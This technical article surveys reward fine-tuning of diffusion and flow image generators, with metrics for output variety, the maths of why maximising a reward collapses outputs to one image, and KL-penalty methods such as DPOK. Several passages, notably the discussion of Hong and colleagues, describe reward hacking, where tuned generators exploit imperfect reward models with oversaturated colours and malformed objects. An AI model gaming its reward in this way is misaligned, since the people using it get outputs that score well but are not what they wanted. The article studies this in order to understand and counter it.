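# Preserving output diversity while fine-tuning diffusion models on a reward

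## Reward tuning of image generators and how variety is measured

Reward tuning is the further training of an image generator so that its images score higher on a reward model, a network or rule that assigns a number to an image, usually together with its prompt. Developers use it because a generator trained on images from the web learns to produce similar ones, while most users want images that look better or follow the prompt more closely. Reward tuning works, but it tends to reduce variety. Given the prompt "a cat", a base model, which is the pretrained generator before any reward tuning, produces a different pose and background for every random seed. After enough reward tuning, the same seeds can all produce nearly the same cat. This loss of variety among images for a single prompt is called diversity collapse.

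### From noise to image

A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise. To build one, developers mix a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, then train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, the prompt and the noise level $t$. The loss is the squared error of the prediction.

Generation runs the other way. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write out the usual loop. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$. The network guesses the noise in the current $x_t$, and subtracting that guess gives a rough estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$. The sampler then mixes this estimate with a slightly smaller dose of the guessed noise, which gives $x_{t-1}$, and goes round again. Each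 round is one denoising step, and 50 steps is a common number. (Stable Diffusion, the family of open models behind most of the experiments in this field, does all of this in a compressed representation, and a decoder turns the result into pixels at the end.)

With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the only randomness is the starting noise, which the seed fixes. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so each step is a draw from a Gaussian, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t, t),\, s_t^2 I)$, where $s_t$ sets how much noise is added. One of the two main ways of tuning on a reward depends on each step being a random draw.

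Flow matching, the method behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, still turns noise into an image but changes what the network predicts. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version, which draws a straight line between image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the velocity along it, $\epsilon - x_0$. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. Only the initial noise is random, which complicates applying reinforcement learning.

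### What a reward model scores

Most of the popular reward models are small additions to CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a common space. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore use both the image and the prompt. Each is a large CLIP model fine-tuned to predict which of two images generated for the same prompt a person would prefer. The preference data for PickScore came from users of a web app, who rated images they had requested themselves. ImageReward is similar but builds on BLIP, another image-and-text network. Other rewards are closer to rules. GenEval checks whether the image contains the objects specified in the prompt, arranged as specified, and an OCR reward checks whether the lettering is correct.

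All of these score one image at a time. Passaro and colleagues decline to use preference scores as evidence of variety because such scores cannot detect a model that produces near-identical images for every seed. If one picture of a cat scores 8 out of 10, fifty copies of it also average 8 out of 10.

### Two ways to tune on a reward

Policy-gradient methods treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the current noisy image together with the prompt and the step number, the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only once the image is finished. DDPO, from Kevin Black and colleagues in 2023, samples a batch of images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The mathematics underneath is an old identity known as REINFORCE:

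$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x_0) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_0)\big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward, so training raises the probability of images whose reward exceeds it. Computing $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ for a whole diffusion model is infeasible, so DDPO instead uses the probability of each Gaussian step, which is easy to compute. DPOK, published in the same year by Ying Fan and colleagues, adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. Newer methods in this family treat the finished image as a single action and approximate its log-probability with the ordinary training loss. Passaro and colleagues cite reports of these methods training up to about 50 times faster at comparable reward.

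Policy gradient methods work with any reward, including a program that returns yes or no. But when the reward model is a neural network, they ignore its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the reward. Backpropagation methods use this gradient. ReFL, from the team behind ImageReward, stops sampling at a random late step, scores the rough estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the final image, and backpropagates the score's gradient to the generator's weights. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, finishes the image first and then backpropagates through the sampling process, usually through only the last few steps. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT trains more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score.

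Both kinds of method usually train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) rather than the full network. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a low-rank matrix $BA$ that is added to it, so the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. The user can then weaken or undo the tuning by scaling down or removing $BA$.

### Forty-five animals

The DRaFT experiments provide an early and much-cited example of diversity collapse. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to maximize the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. This was a small run, and runs of this size took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips. The images improved at first, but as training continued and the score kept rising, they became more alike, until the model produced very similar high-reward images. The paper shows this with samples from successive points in training, without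 a diversity score, but later work has measured the effect many times.

Clark and colleagues and several later papers call this loss of diversity "reward hacking", but it is better to keep the two ideas apart. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, use the term in its usual sense, where a model scores higher on an imperfect proxy while doing worse on what people actually wanted. They tuned Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, on several rewards in turn. The preference reward HPS gave garish, oversaturated colours, and an object-detector reward gave plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried gave structural errors such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. A model can hack its reward in these ways while its images remain varied. It can also collapse to the same flawless portrait for every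 seed, and a viewer who saw only one image would find nothing wrong.

The separation is also substantive, because a better reward alone would not cure the collapse. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that unrestrained maximization collapses onto the top-scoring image whatever the reward. The reward deficiencies that Clark and colleagues infer from the animal result therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

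Images from reward-tuned models often stop matching their prompts and become less varied at the same time. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, show four successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a DRaFT run on the aesthetic score. The images turn into abstract texture and stop matching their prompts, which Kang and colleagues call semantic collapse. Their backgrounds and textures also become more alike. Detecting the two problems requires different measures, prompt-alignment scores such as ImageReward for the first and distances between images for the second.

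### Putting a number on variety

The most common approach is to generate a batch of images for one prompt, measure how far apart each pair is, and take the average. What varies is the ruler. LPIPS compares images patch by patch, using the internal features of an image classifier, and mostly registers colour and texture. DreamSim is a newer distance, trained to agree with human judgments of similarity, and it also responds to layout and pose. If $z(x)$ is an image's DreamSim feature vector, scaled to length 1, then the diversity of a model is

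$$\mathrm{Div} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - z(x)^\top z(x')\big] = 1 - \big\|\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\big\|^2$$

This measure is 0 when all the images are the same and grows as they spread out. Passaro and colleagues measured 0.302 for the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval prompts, with 64 images per prompt. Five checkpoints from existing tuning methods, all with GenEval scores of 0.94 or 0.95 (the base model gets 0.63), had values between 0.095 and 0.155, a loss of about half to two-thirds of the measured variety. Figures from different papers can't be compared directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, report about 0.65 for the same base model because they use squared distances and their own set of prompts.

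Average distance has two weaknesses as a measure of variety. First, Liu and colleagues warn that noisy or low-quality images can exaggerate diversity signals, since a broken image is far from every other image, including other broken ones. Second, an average reveals little about how the images are arranged. Suppose that 64 images form two groups of 32 exact duplicates, and that the two groups have nothing in common. The average distance is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 if all 64 images differ and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, though users would call this second batch far more varied.

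The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced, can tell these two batches apart. It takes the matrix of all pairwise similarities, divides it by the number of images, computes the entropy of its eigenvalues and exponentiates the result. The score can be read as an effective number of distinct images, from 1 (all alike) up to the size of the batch (all different). The two piles of duplicates score 2 and the other batch scores about 15. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, names the score's dependence on the choice of similarity function, which depends in turn on the image encoder, as its main drawback. Junk images also inflate the score.

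Neither of these measures refers to the base model, but the remaining ones measure how much of the base model's range has survived. Generalized recall draws a sphere around each of the tuned model's images in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour (Jena and colleagues use $k=10$), and calculates the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. The base model itself scores 1. A tuned model can lose recall by producing fewer kinds of picture, or by producing just as many kinds that differ from the base model's. For example, Liu and colleagues report that CADS, a method that adds noise to the prompt signal while the image is being made, raised the DreamSim diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.748 to 0.781 and its Vendi score from 79 to 83, but lowered recall from 1 to 0.66.

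Fréchet inception distance, or FID, has the same trouble in a more visible form. It summarizes each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features in a standard classifier, then computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term of FID measures only displacement. If the tuning is meant to make images more painterly, a model that succeeds and keeps all its variety will still have a high (bad) FID against the base model. Jena and colleagues sketch a case where a model whose outputs have not shifted but have become less varied gets a better FID than one whose outputs have shifted and kept their full spread. FID also needs a lot of images. *It's Never Too Late* (2026), a paper on restoring variety to collapsed models, treats FID estimates from 2,212 images as unreliable, while Passaro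 and colleagues compute theirs from 64 images per prompt. Such figures can perhaps rank models that one team has measured in the same way, but they mean very little on their own.

Jena and colleagues propose the spectral covariance distance to get around the displacement problem. It ignores the means, aligns the main axes of the two clouds of features and compares only how far each cloud extends along them, using the sum of squared differences between corresponding eigenvalues, $\sum_i (\lambda_1^{(i)} - \lambda_2^{(i)})^2$. The measure therefore doesn't penalize a desired change of style. But aligning the axes also discards information about what varies, so a model that lost all its variety in pose and gained an equal amount in backgrounds could get a perfect score. Sample size is also a problem, because Jena and colleagues had 2,000 images (40 prompts with 50 images each), fewer than the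 2,048 dimensions of their feature vectors.

Agreement between several measures is therefore stronger evidence of diversity than a large gain on any one of them, especially when the tuning method's training objective included that measure. Passaro and colleagues exclude comparisons on such measures from their count of wins and losses.

### Reading a reward-diversity frontier

Even a perfect measure of diversity would not be enough to compare two methods, because a model that is never tuned keeps all of its diversity. Researchers therefore compare how much diversity remains at a given level of reward, plotting reward on one axis and diversity on the other. The base model sits at one end, with low reward and full diversity, and a model tuned without restraint sits at the other. Each method traces a curve between them. A method's reward-diversity frontier is the highest diversity it reaches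 at each level of reward, and one method is better than another where it keeps more diversity at the same reward.

There are two ways to trace the curve, and Kang and colleagues use both. The first is to evaluate successive checkpoints of a single run, since reward normally rises and diversity falls as training proceeds. The second is to vary a setting, such as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, and plot the end point of each run. The second way can take a lot of compute. Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50, each in a separate four-hour run on eight H100 GPUs.

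Comparing methods at a single checkpoint each can be very misleading, because a method that learns slowly will look like one that preserves variety. In an ablation, Kang and colleagues tested their method, SQDF, with and without a replay buffer, which lets it reuse earlier samples. With the buffer, the model reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.58; without it, 8.06 and 0.56. They conclude that the buffer preserves diversity, and they cite further runs in support. They may well be right, but from these two results alone one can't tell whether the buffer gives more diversity at the same reward or only leaves the model at an earlier point on the same reward-diversity curve. In another of their experiments, SQDF and an older method, SEIKO, ended at nearly the same aesthetic score, 7.87 and 7.80, but their diversities were 0.53 and 0.24. Slow learning can't explain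 that gap, because the rewards are closely matched.

Passaro and colleagues build this matching into their protocol. For each of three training seeds, they evaluate the first checkpoint that reaches a fixed reward, and a configuration counts as reaching it only if all three seeds do. This takes less work than measuring a full curve and is much better than comparing each run's final checkpoint. It depends on saving checkpoints often enough. One of the older methods in their comparison jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two checkpoints, so they had to evaluate it at 0.94 when the target was 0.95. Matching at one reward level also doesn't show how the methods compare at other levels, where their curves may cross.

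High reward scores can also be misleading, because the highest-scoring images may be products of reward hacking. In that case, a method that keeps "more diversity at higher reward" is only producing a wider variety of bad images. To check for this, Kang and colleagues plot prompt-alignment scores that the model was not trained on next to the diversity curves. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) likewise supplements reward-DreamSim frontiers with tests on unseen rewards.

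## Why maximizing a reward removes variety

Diversity falls as reward rises on nearly every reward-diversity curve, mainly because reward tuning, in its plain form, maximizes the average score of the generator's images. That average is highest when every image scores as well as the best one, so the optimal generator produces only the highest-scoring image.

### The highest average belongs to a single image

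The proof by Jena and colleagues comes down to one inequality. Fix a prompt, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the tuned generator produces image $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx \;\le\; r_{\max}\int p(x)\,dx = r_{\max}$$

The two sides are equal only if $p$ puts no probability on images that score below $r_{\max}$. If a single image $x^*$ has the top score, the optimum puts all the probability on $x^*$, and the generator produces that image for every seed. Moving any probability to another image lowers the average reward. The same argument applies to each prompt separately, so a perfectly tuned model would produce only one image per prompt.

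The proof makes no assumptions about the training method and very few about the reward. It assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, which no real network can, and it doesn't show how quickly training approaches the optimum. Jena and colleagues still saw a large loss of variety when they trained only a LoRA, which restricts the model much further.

Ties matter more, because if several images share the top score, every mixture of them is optimal, from an even spread to a single image repeated. Jena and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward is not flat at its maximum. That seems fair for PickScore, which rarely gives two images exactly the same score, but less fair for a rule like GenEval, where a very varied model could have a perfect score. Yet the high-scoring GenEval checkpoints that Passaro and colleagues measured had lost much of their variety, which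 suggests that the location of the optimum doesn't fully explain the loss.

### Dropout only changes which image wins

Clark and colleagues blamed the collapse on deficiencies in the reward. In one experiment, they tried to make the reward harder to exploit by adding dropout to the aesthetic classifier. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units each time the classifier scores an image, so the generator never trains against quite the same classifier twice. The images still collapsed, even at dropout rates as high as 0.95.

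Jena and colleagues explain why. Let $u$ be the random choice of units to switch off. Since $u$ doesn't depend on the image, the order of averaging doesn't matter:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}[r_u(x)] = \mathbb{E}_x[\tilde r(x)], \qquad \tilde r(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[r_u(x)]$$

The averaged score $\tilde r$ is also a fixed reward with its own best image, so the proof applies to it unchanged. Dropout might make that image less strange, which would help against reward hacking, but maximizing $\tilde r$ still leads to a single image. The same is true of any fixed weighted sum of reward models.

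### What a KL penalty changes

To escape the proof, the reward has to depend on what the generator is already producing. A KL penalty has this effect. Writing $p_0$ for the base model's distribution, the penalized objective is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

where the KL weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), a paper on language models, points out that $J$ is still an expected reward, but of a new reward that depends on the model. By the definition of KL divergence, this new reward is $r(x) - \beta \log (p(x)/p_0(x))$. It falls as the tuned model produces $x$ more often than the base model did, so no image can stay the best one however often the model repeats it.

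The optimum takes only a few lines of algebra. Put both terms under one expectation and factor out $-\beta$:

$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \int p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}dx$, turns it into one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(p) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z$$

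The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $p^*$ is the unique maximizer. $p^*$ is the reward-weighted base distribution, which is the base model's distribution with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose that for the prompt "a cat" a base model makes photographs 50% of the time, drawings 30% and oil paintings 20%, and the reward model scores them 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 respectively. The table below shows the formula's optimum at each KL weight. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is an effective number of kinds of image, similar to the Vendi score.

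| KL weight $\beta$ | Photographs | Drawings | Paintings | Mean reward | Effective kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 2.87 |
| 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 2.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Variety first rises and then falls as tuning gets stronger. The reward happens to be higher for the kinds that the base model produces less often, so a little tuning evens out the proportions, and at $\beta = 0.22$ reward and variety are both higher than in the base model. If the highest-scoring kind had also been the most common, variety would have fallen from the start. The most serious loss comes as $\beta$ drops from 0.1 to 0.02, when the effective number of kinds falls by more than half for a final 0.06 gain in reward.

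The penalty fails to preserve variety when $\beta$ is small. Producing only paintings has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$ from the base model. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1.61 units of reward, which is more than any image could receive. At $\beta = 0.02$, it is only 0.03, against a gain of 0.13. Real images behave similarly. The penalty does prevent the model from producing one exact image forever, since the base model gives any exact image essentially no probability. But if the base model produces a cluster of near-identical cats once in a million samples, restricting the model to that cluster adds a penalty of only about $14\beta$, which is negligible if $\beta$ is small compared with the differences in reward.

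### Collapse by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings fall in the bottom rows of such a table. Their main tool is the ratio between two outputs at the optimum, in which $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \log\frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)} + \frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}$$

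Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimum makes the higher-reward output $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. A model at this optimum would in practice never produce the lower-reward output. More compute or a better optimizer would only bring the model closer to this optimum.

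If two outputs have equal rewards, the second term vanishes and their probability ratio stays the same as in the base model at every $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a good answer that the base model rarely gives stays rare. They call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. Most work on image generators uses a looser standard, usually that fine-tuning should keep the base model's variety, and the equal-reward case meets it.

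When rewards and base probabilities both differ, the two terms can cancel. A rarer but better output overtakes a commoner one at

$$\beta = \frac{r(x_2)-r(x_1)}{\log p_0(x_1)-\log p_0(x_2)}$$

For the paintings and photographs above, the formula gives $0.2/\log 2.5 \approx 0.22$, the row where the two are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good regions, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. It predicted a switch at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the more likely region under the trained model did change between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. They also show that reversing the KL divergence, which is often recommended for covering more modes, changes the optimum but doesn't by itself guarantee variety.

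*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It gives a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, based on the fact that $p^*$ gives every output a nonzero probability if $p_0$ does. But a nonzero probability can still be too small to preserve variety in practice. In the bottom row of the table, the probability of a photograph is about 1 in 9,000.

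GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to rescale the reward so that the optimum is itself varied. They choose a threshold $\tau$ for a good output. From the good outputs in the batch they pick as an anchor $z$ the one that the base model finds most likely, and they replace the reward of every good output $x$ with

$$\bar r(x) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(x)\big)$$

Outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting $\bar r$ into the formula for $p^*$ cancels $p_0(x)$, so all good outputs become equally likely. With a threshold of 0.9 and $\beta = 0.02$, drawings and paintings would each have a probability of about 0.50. The effective number of kinds would rise from 1.06 to 2.06, and the mean reward would fall from 1.00 to 0.95. The rescaling removes the distinction between good outputs and the best ones, and its result depends heavily on the threshold.

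The method, called MARA, was tested on language and chemistry models, not on image generators. In a creative question-answering task, it scored higher than two standard algorithms on a reward model not used in its training and on two of three diversity measures, but not on the one based on meaning. In drug design, it found more distinct high-scoring molecules on average (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but by a broader measure they covered no more of chemical space, and somewhat less in that setting. Applying MARA to image diffusion models would take extra work because it needs $\log p_0(x)$, which a diffusion model, unlike a language model, does not provide directly.

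### How training gets there

The optimum only describes where training should end up. For the path, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, treat a model's output for one prompt as a mixture of visual modes, such as different compositions or lighting styles. Mode $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the images and an average reward $\bar r_k$. Without a penalty, they state, the shares follow the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing populations:

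$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

A mode grows if it scores above the current average and shrinks if it scores below. As the better modes grow, the average rises, so a mode that was above average can fall below it. In the end only the mode with the highest average reward remains.

This equation has the exact solution $w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$, which is the same reward-weighted base distribution as before, with $\beta = 1/t$. The table above therefore also shows a training run without a penalty at times 1, 4.5, 10 and 50. In this idealized setting, stopping early and adding a KL penalty lead to the same distributions.

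The replicator equation leaves the ratio between two equally good modes alone, but actual training may not. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax, where each outcome has an adjustable score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Let $a_i$ be the amount by which outcome $i$'s reward exceeds the current average. Then

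$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each outcome's probability multiplies its update. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one increases its lead, so a kind of picture can lose ground to an equally good one simply because it was rarer at the start. Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting collapse as inevitable and exponential. That is too strong for tied outcomes. Once the poor outcomes have nearly gone, the average is close to the top reward, so both advantages are close to zero and the drift becomes very slow. If the tied outcomes are the only ones, their probabilities don't change.

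A KL penalty should counteract these forces, but its pull depends on what the model samples. Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, split the gradient of the penalized objective into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\; r(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\Big]$$

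They call the first part the reward pull and the second the diversity push-back. Both are averages over images that the current model produces, so once the model stops producing a kind of image, the penalty provides no signal about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains more generally that this direction of KL divergence penalizes a model only where the model places probability.

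The cat example shows how this can trap a model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, so that the optimum has 18% photographs, but training has overshot and only 1 image in 10,000 is a photograph, with almost all the rest paintings. The reward after the penalty would be $0.8 + 0.1\log(0.5/0.0001) \approx 1.65$ for a photograph and about 0.84 for a painting, so a single photograph in a batch would push the model strongly towards producing more of them. But fewer than 1% of 64-image batches would contain one, and without one the update has no direct evidence that photographs should be more common.

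Liu and colleagues describe the result as a local minimum. For a simple table of probabilities, "plateau" would be more accurate, because the penalized objective is strictly concave. Progress can be extremely slow in some regions, but there is no local optimum besides the global one. A neural network could have other local optima. It also shares weights between kinds of image, so an update on paintings can raise or lower the probability of photographs.

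### Two kinds of collapse

A KL-penalized model can therefore lose variety in two ways. Its target, the reward-weighted base distribution, may itself be narrow, or the target may be varied but training may fail to reach it. A larger $\beta$ or a rescaled reward can address the first problem because it changes the target. If the target is already varied, better coverage of rare images during training helps the model reach it.

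GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to the objective, whose optimum can itself lack variety, but in one of their experiments training seems to have missed the optimum. They trained a small language model to answer either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of KL weights, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most gave "1", which the base model preferred, so some apparently gave "2". With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio, in which "1" is more likely, so a run that ends on "2" can't have reached it. Sinha and colleagues found something similar on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. They added an entropy bonus, which makes an even split optimal, but training still put most of the probability on one region.

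The evidence for image generators is less clear. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore using group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each image against others for the same prompt. DreamSim diversity fell from 0.75 to 0.38 without a KL penalty and to 0.42 with one, and the penalized model also had the lower reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.40 with it. A penalty can therefore fail to preserve variety, but these results could occur either because the optimum itself is narrow or because training missed it. To distinguish the two, one could draw many images from the base model, resample them with weights $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and measure the variety of the result. If it is much higher than the tuned model's, training missed the optimum. The test is only practical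 when $\beta$ is fairly large, because at small values a few images carry nearly all the weight.

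## KL penalties to the base model

The KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model's distribution over finished images with the base model's. For a diffusion model, this divergence can't be calculated directly, because the probability of an image $x_0$ is an integral over every sequence of noisier images that could have led to it, $p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,dx_{1:T}$, which has no closed form. (Language models don't have this problem, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.) *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) instead penalizes an upper bound on the divergence that is easy to compute. Most later penalties are versions of this one, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) still describes regularization towards the base model as the common remedy for reward hacking.

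### From finished images to single steps

The derivation starts by comparing whole denoising paths instead of finished images. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, and a finished image is a path without its noisy states, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_0(x_0)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_0(x_{0:T})\big)$$

Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, and each step depends only on the current noisy image. The probability of a path is therefore a product with one factor per step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise cancels:

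$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_0(x_{0:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_0(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

Each term compares two Gaussians with the same variance $s_t^2$. The KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2s_t^2$. In the standard sampler the mean is $\mu_\theta = \big(x_t - \tfrac{\eta_t}{\sigma_t}\epsilon_\theta\big)/\sqrt{1-\eta_t}$, where $\eta_t$ is the variance of the noise that separates $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$ in training. Both models receive the same $x_t$, so it cancels too, and the term for step $t$ becomes

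$$w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{\eta_t^2}{2 s_t^2 (1-\eta_t)\,\sigma_t^2}$$

To compute the penalty, the training program generates an image with the tuned model, runs a frozen copy of the base model on each intermediate noisy image, and adds up the squared differences between the two models' predictions. For a flow-matching model with a noisy sampler, the mean of each sampling step is linear in the predicted velocity, so the penalty is likewise a weighted squared difference between velocities.

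Many implementations drop $w_t$. Jena and colleagues do so for noise predictions, and *FewStepRL* (2026), a method for generators that need only a few denoising steps, uses an unweighted mean squared difference between velocities. The unweighted version also works with deterministic samplers, where $s_t = 0$ and $w_t$ is infinite. In that case, it is only loosely related to the KL divergence between the image distributions.

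### What the bound loses

The bound is loose whenever the tuned model reaches the same images by a different route. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the exact gap, which is the average divergence between the two models' routes to a given image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_0(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the base model fixes whether a cat faces left or right at the tenth step, the tuned model fixes it at the twentieth, and both produce half of each. The finished images have the same distribution, so the divergence between the two models' outputs is zero. The sum of the divergences at each step is still positive, so the penalty pushes the tuned model back towards fixing the direction at the tenth step, for no benefit.

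This problem disappears at the optimum. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on control tasks, proves that penalizing whole paths leads to the same optimum as penalizing final outputs. The best distribution over paths multiplies the probability of each base-model path by $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$. Since that factor depends only on the final image, the paths to an image keep their relative probabilities, and the gap between the two penalties is zero. The argument requires the starting noise to carry almost no information about the final image. Otherwise the optimum would make some starting noises more common than others, which is impossible when the sampler always draws from the same Gaussian. The optimal-control methods discussed later address this condition.

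DPOK also simplifies the gradient. A change to an early step alters both the disagreement at that step and the noisy images that later steps receive. Fan and colleagues leave out the second effect because calculating it takes a lot of computation, and report that training works well without it. The resulting update pulls the two models' predictions together on the noisy images the tuned model produces, but does not steer the tuned model away from noisy images on which the two models disagree.

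### DPOK against supervised tuning

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, using ImageReward as the reward and mostly training on one prompt at a time. The four prompts tested colour (a green rabbit), composition (a cat and a dog), counting (four wolves) and location (a dog on the moon). They compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, which trained on 20,000 images generated beforehand by the base model and gave more weight to those with higher rewards. DPOK also used 20,000 images per prompt, but generated them with the model as it trained.

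To make the comparison fair, Fan and colleagues gave supervised tuning a KL penalty too, and tried two forms. One adds a constant to every image's reward, which evens out the weights. It barely improved the look of the images and tended to lower ImageReward. The other penalizes the squared difference from the base model's output on the fixed images. It reduced oversaturation, but lowered ImageReward a lot at high strengths. The main comparison used this second form, and DPOK still reached a higher ImageReward on all four prompts. Eight raters compared sets of four images and, on average, preferred DPOK's results for both prompt alignment and image quality.

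The test of the penalty itself was smaller and used only the green rabbit prompt. Without the penalty, DPOK produced some oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. The penalized model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. In a larger run on 104 prompts, its ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while its aesthetic score barely changed (5.39 to 5.43).

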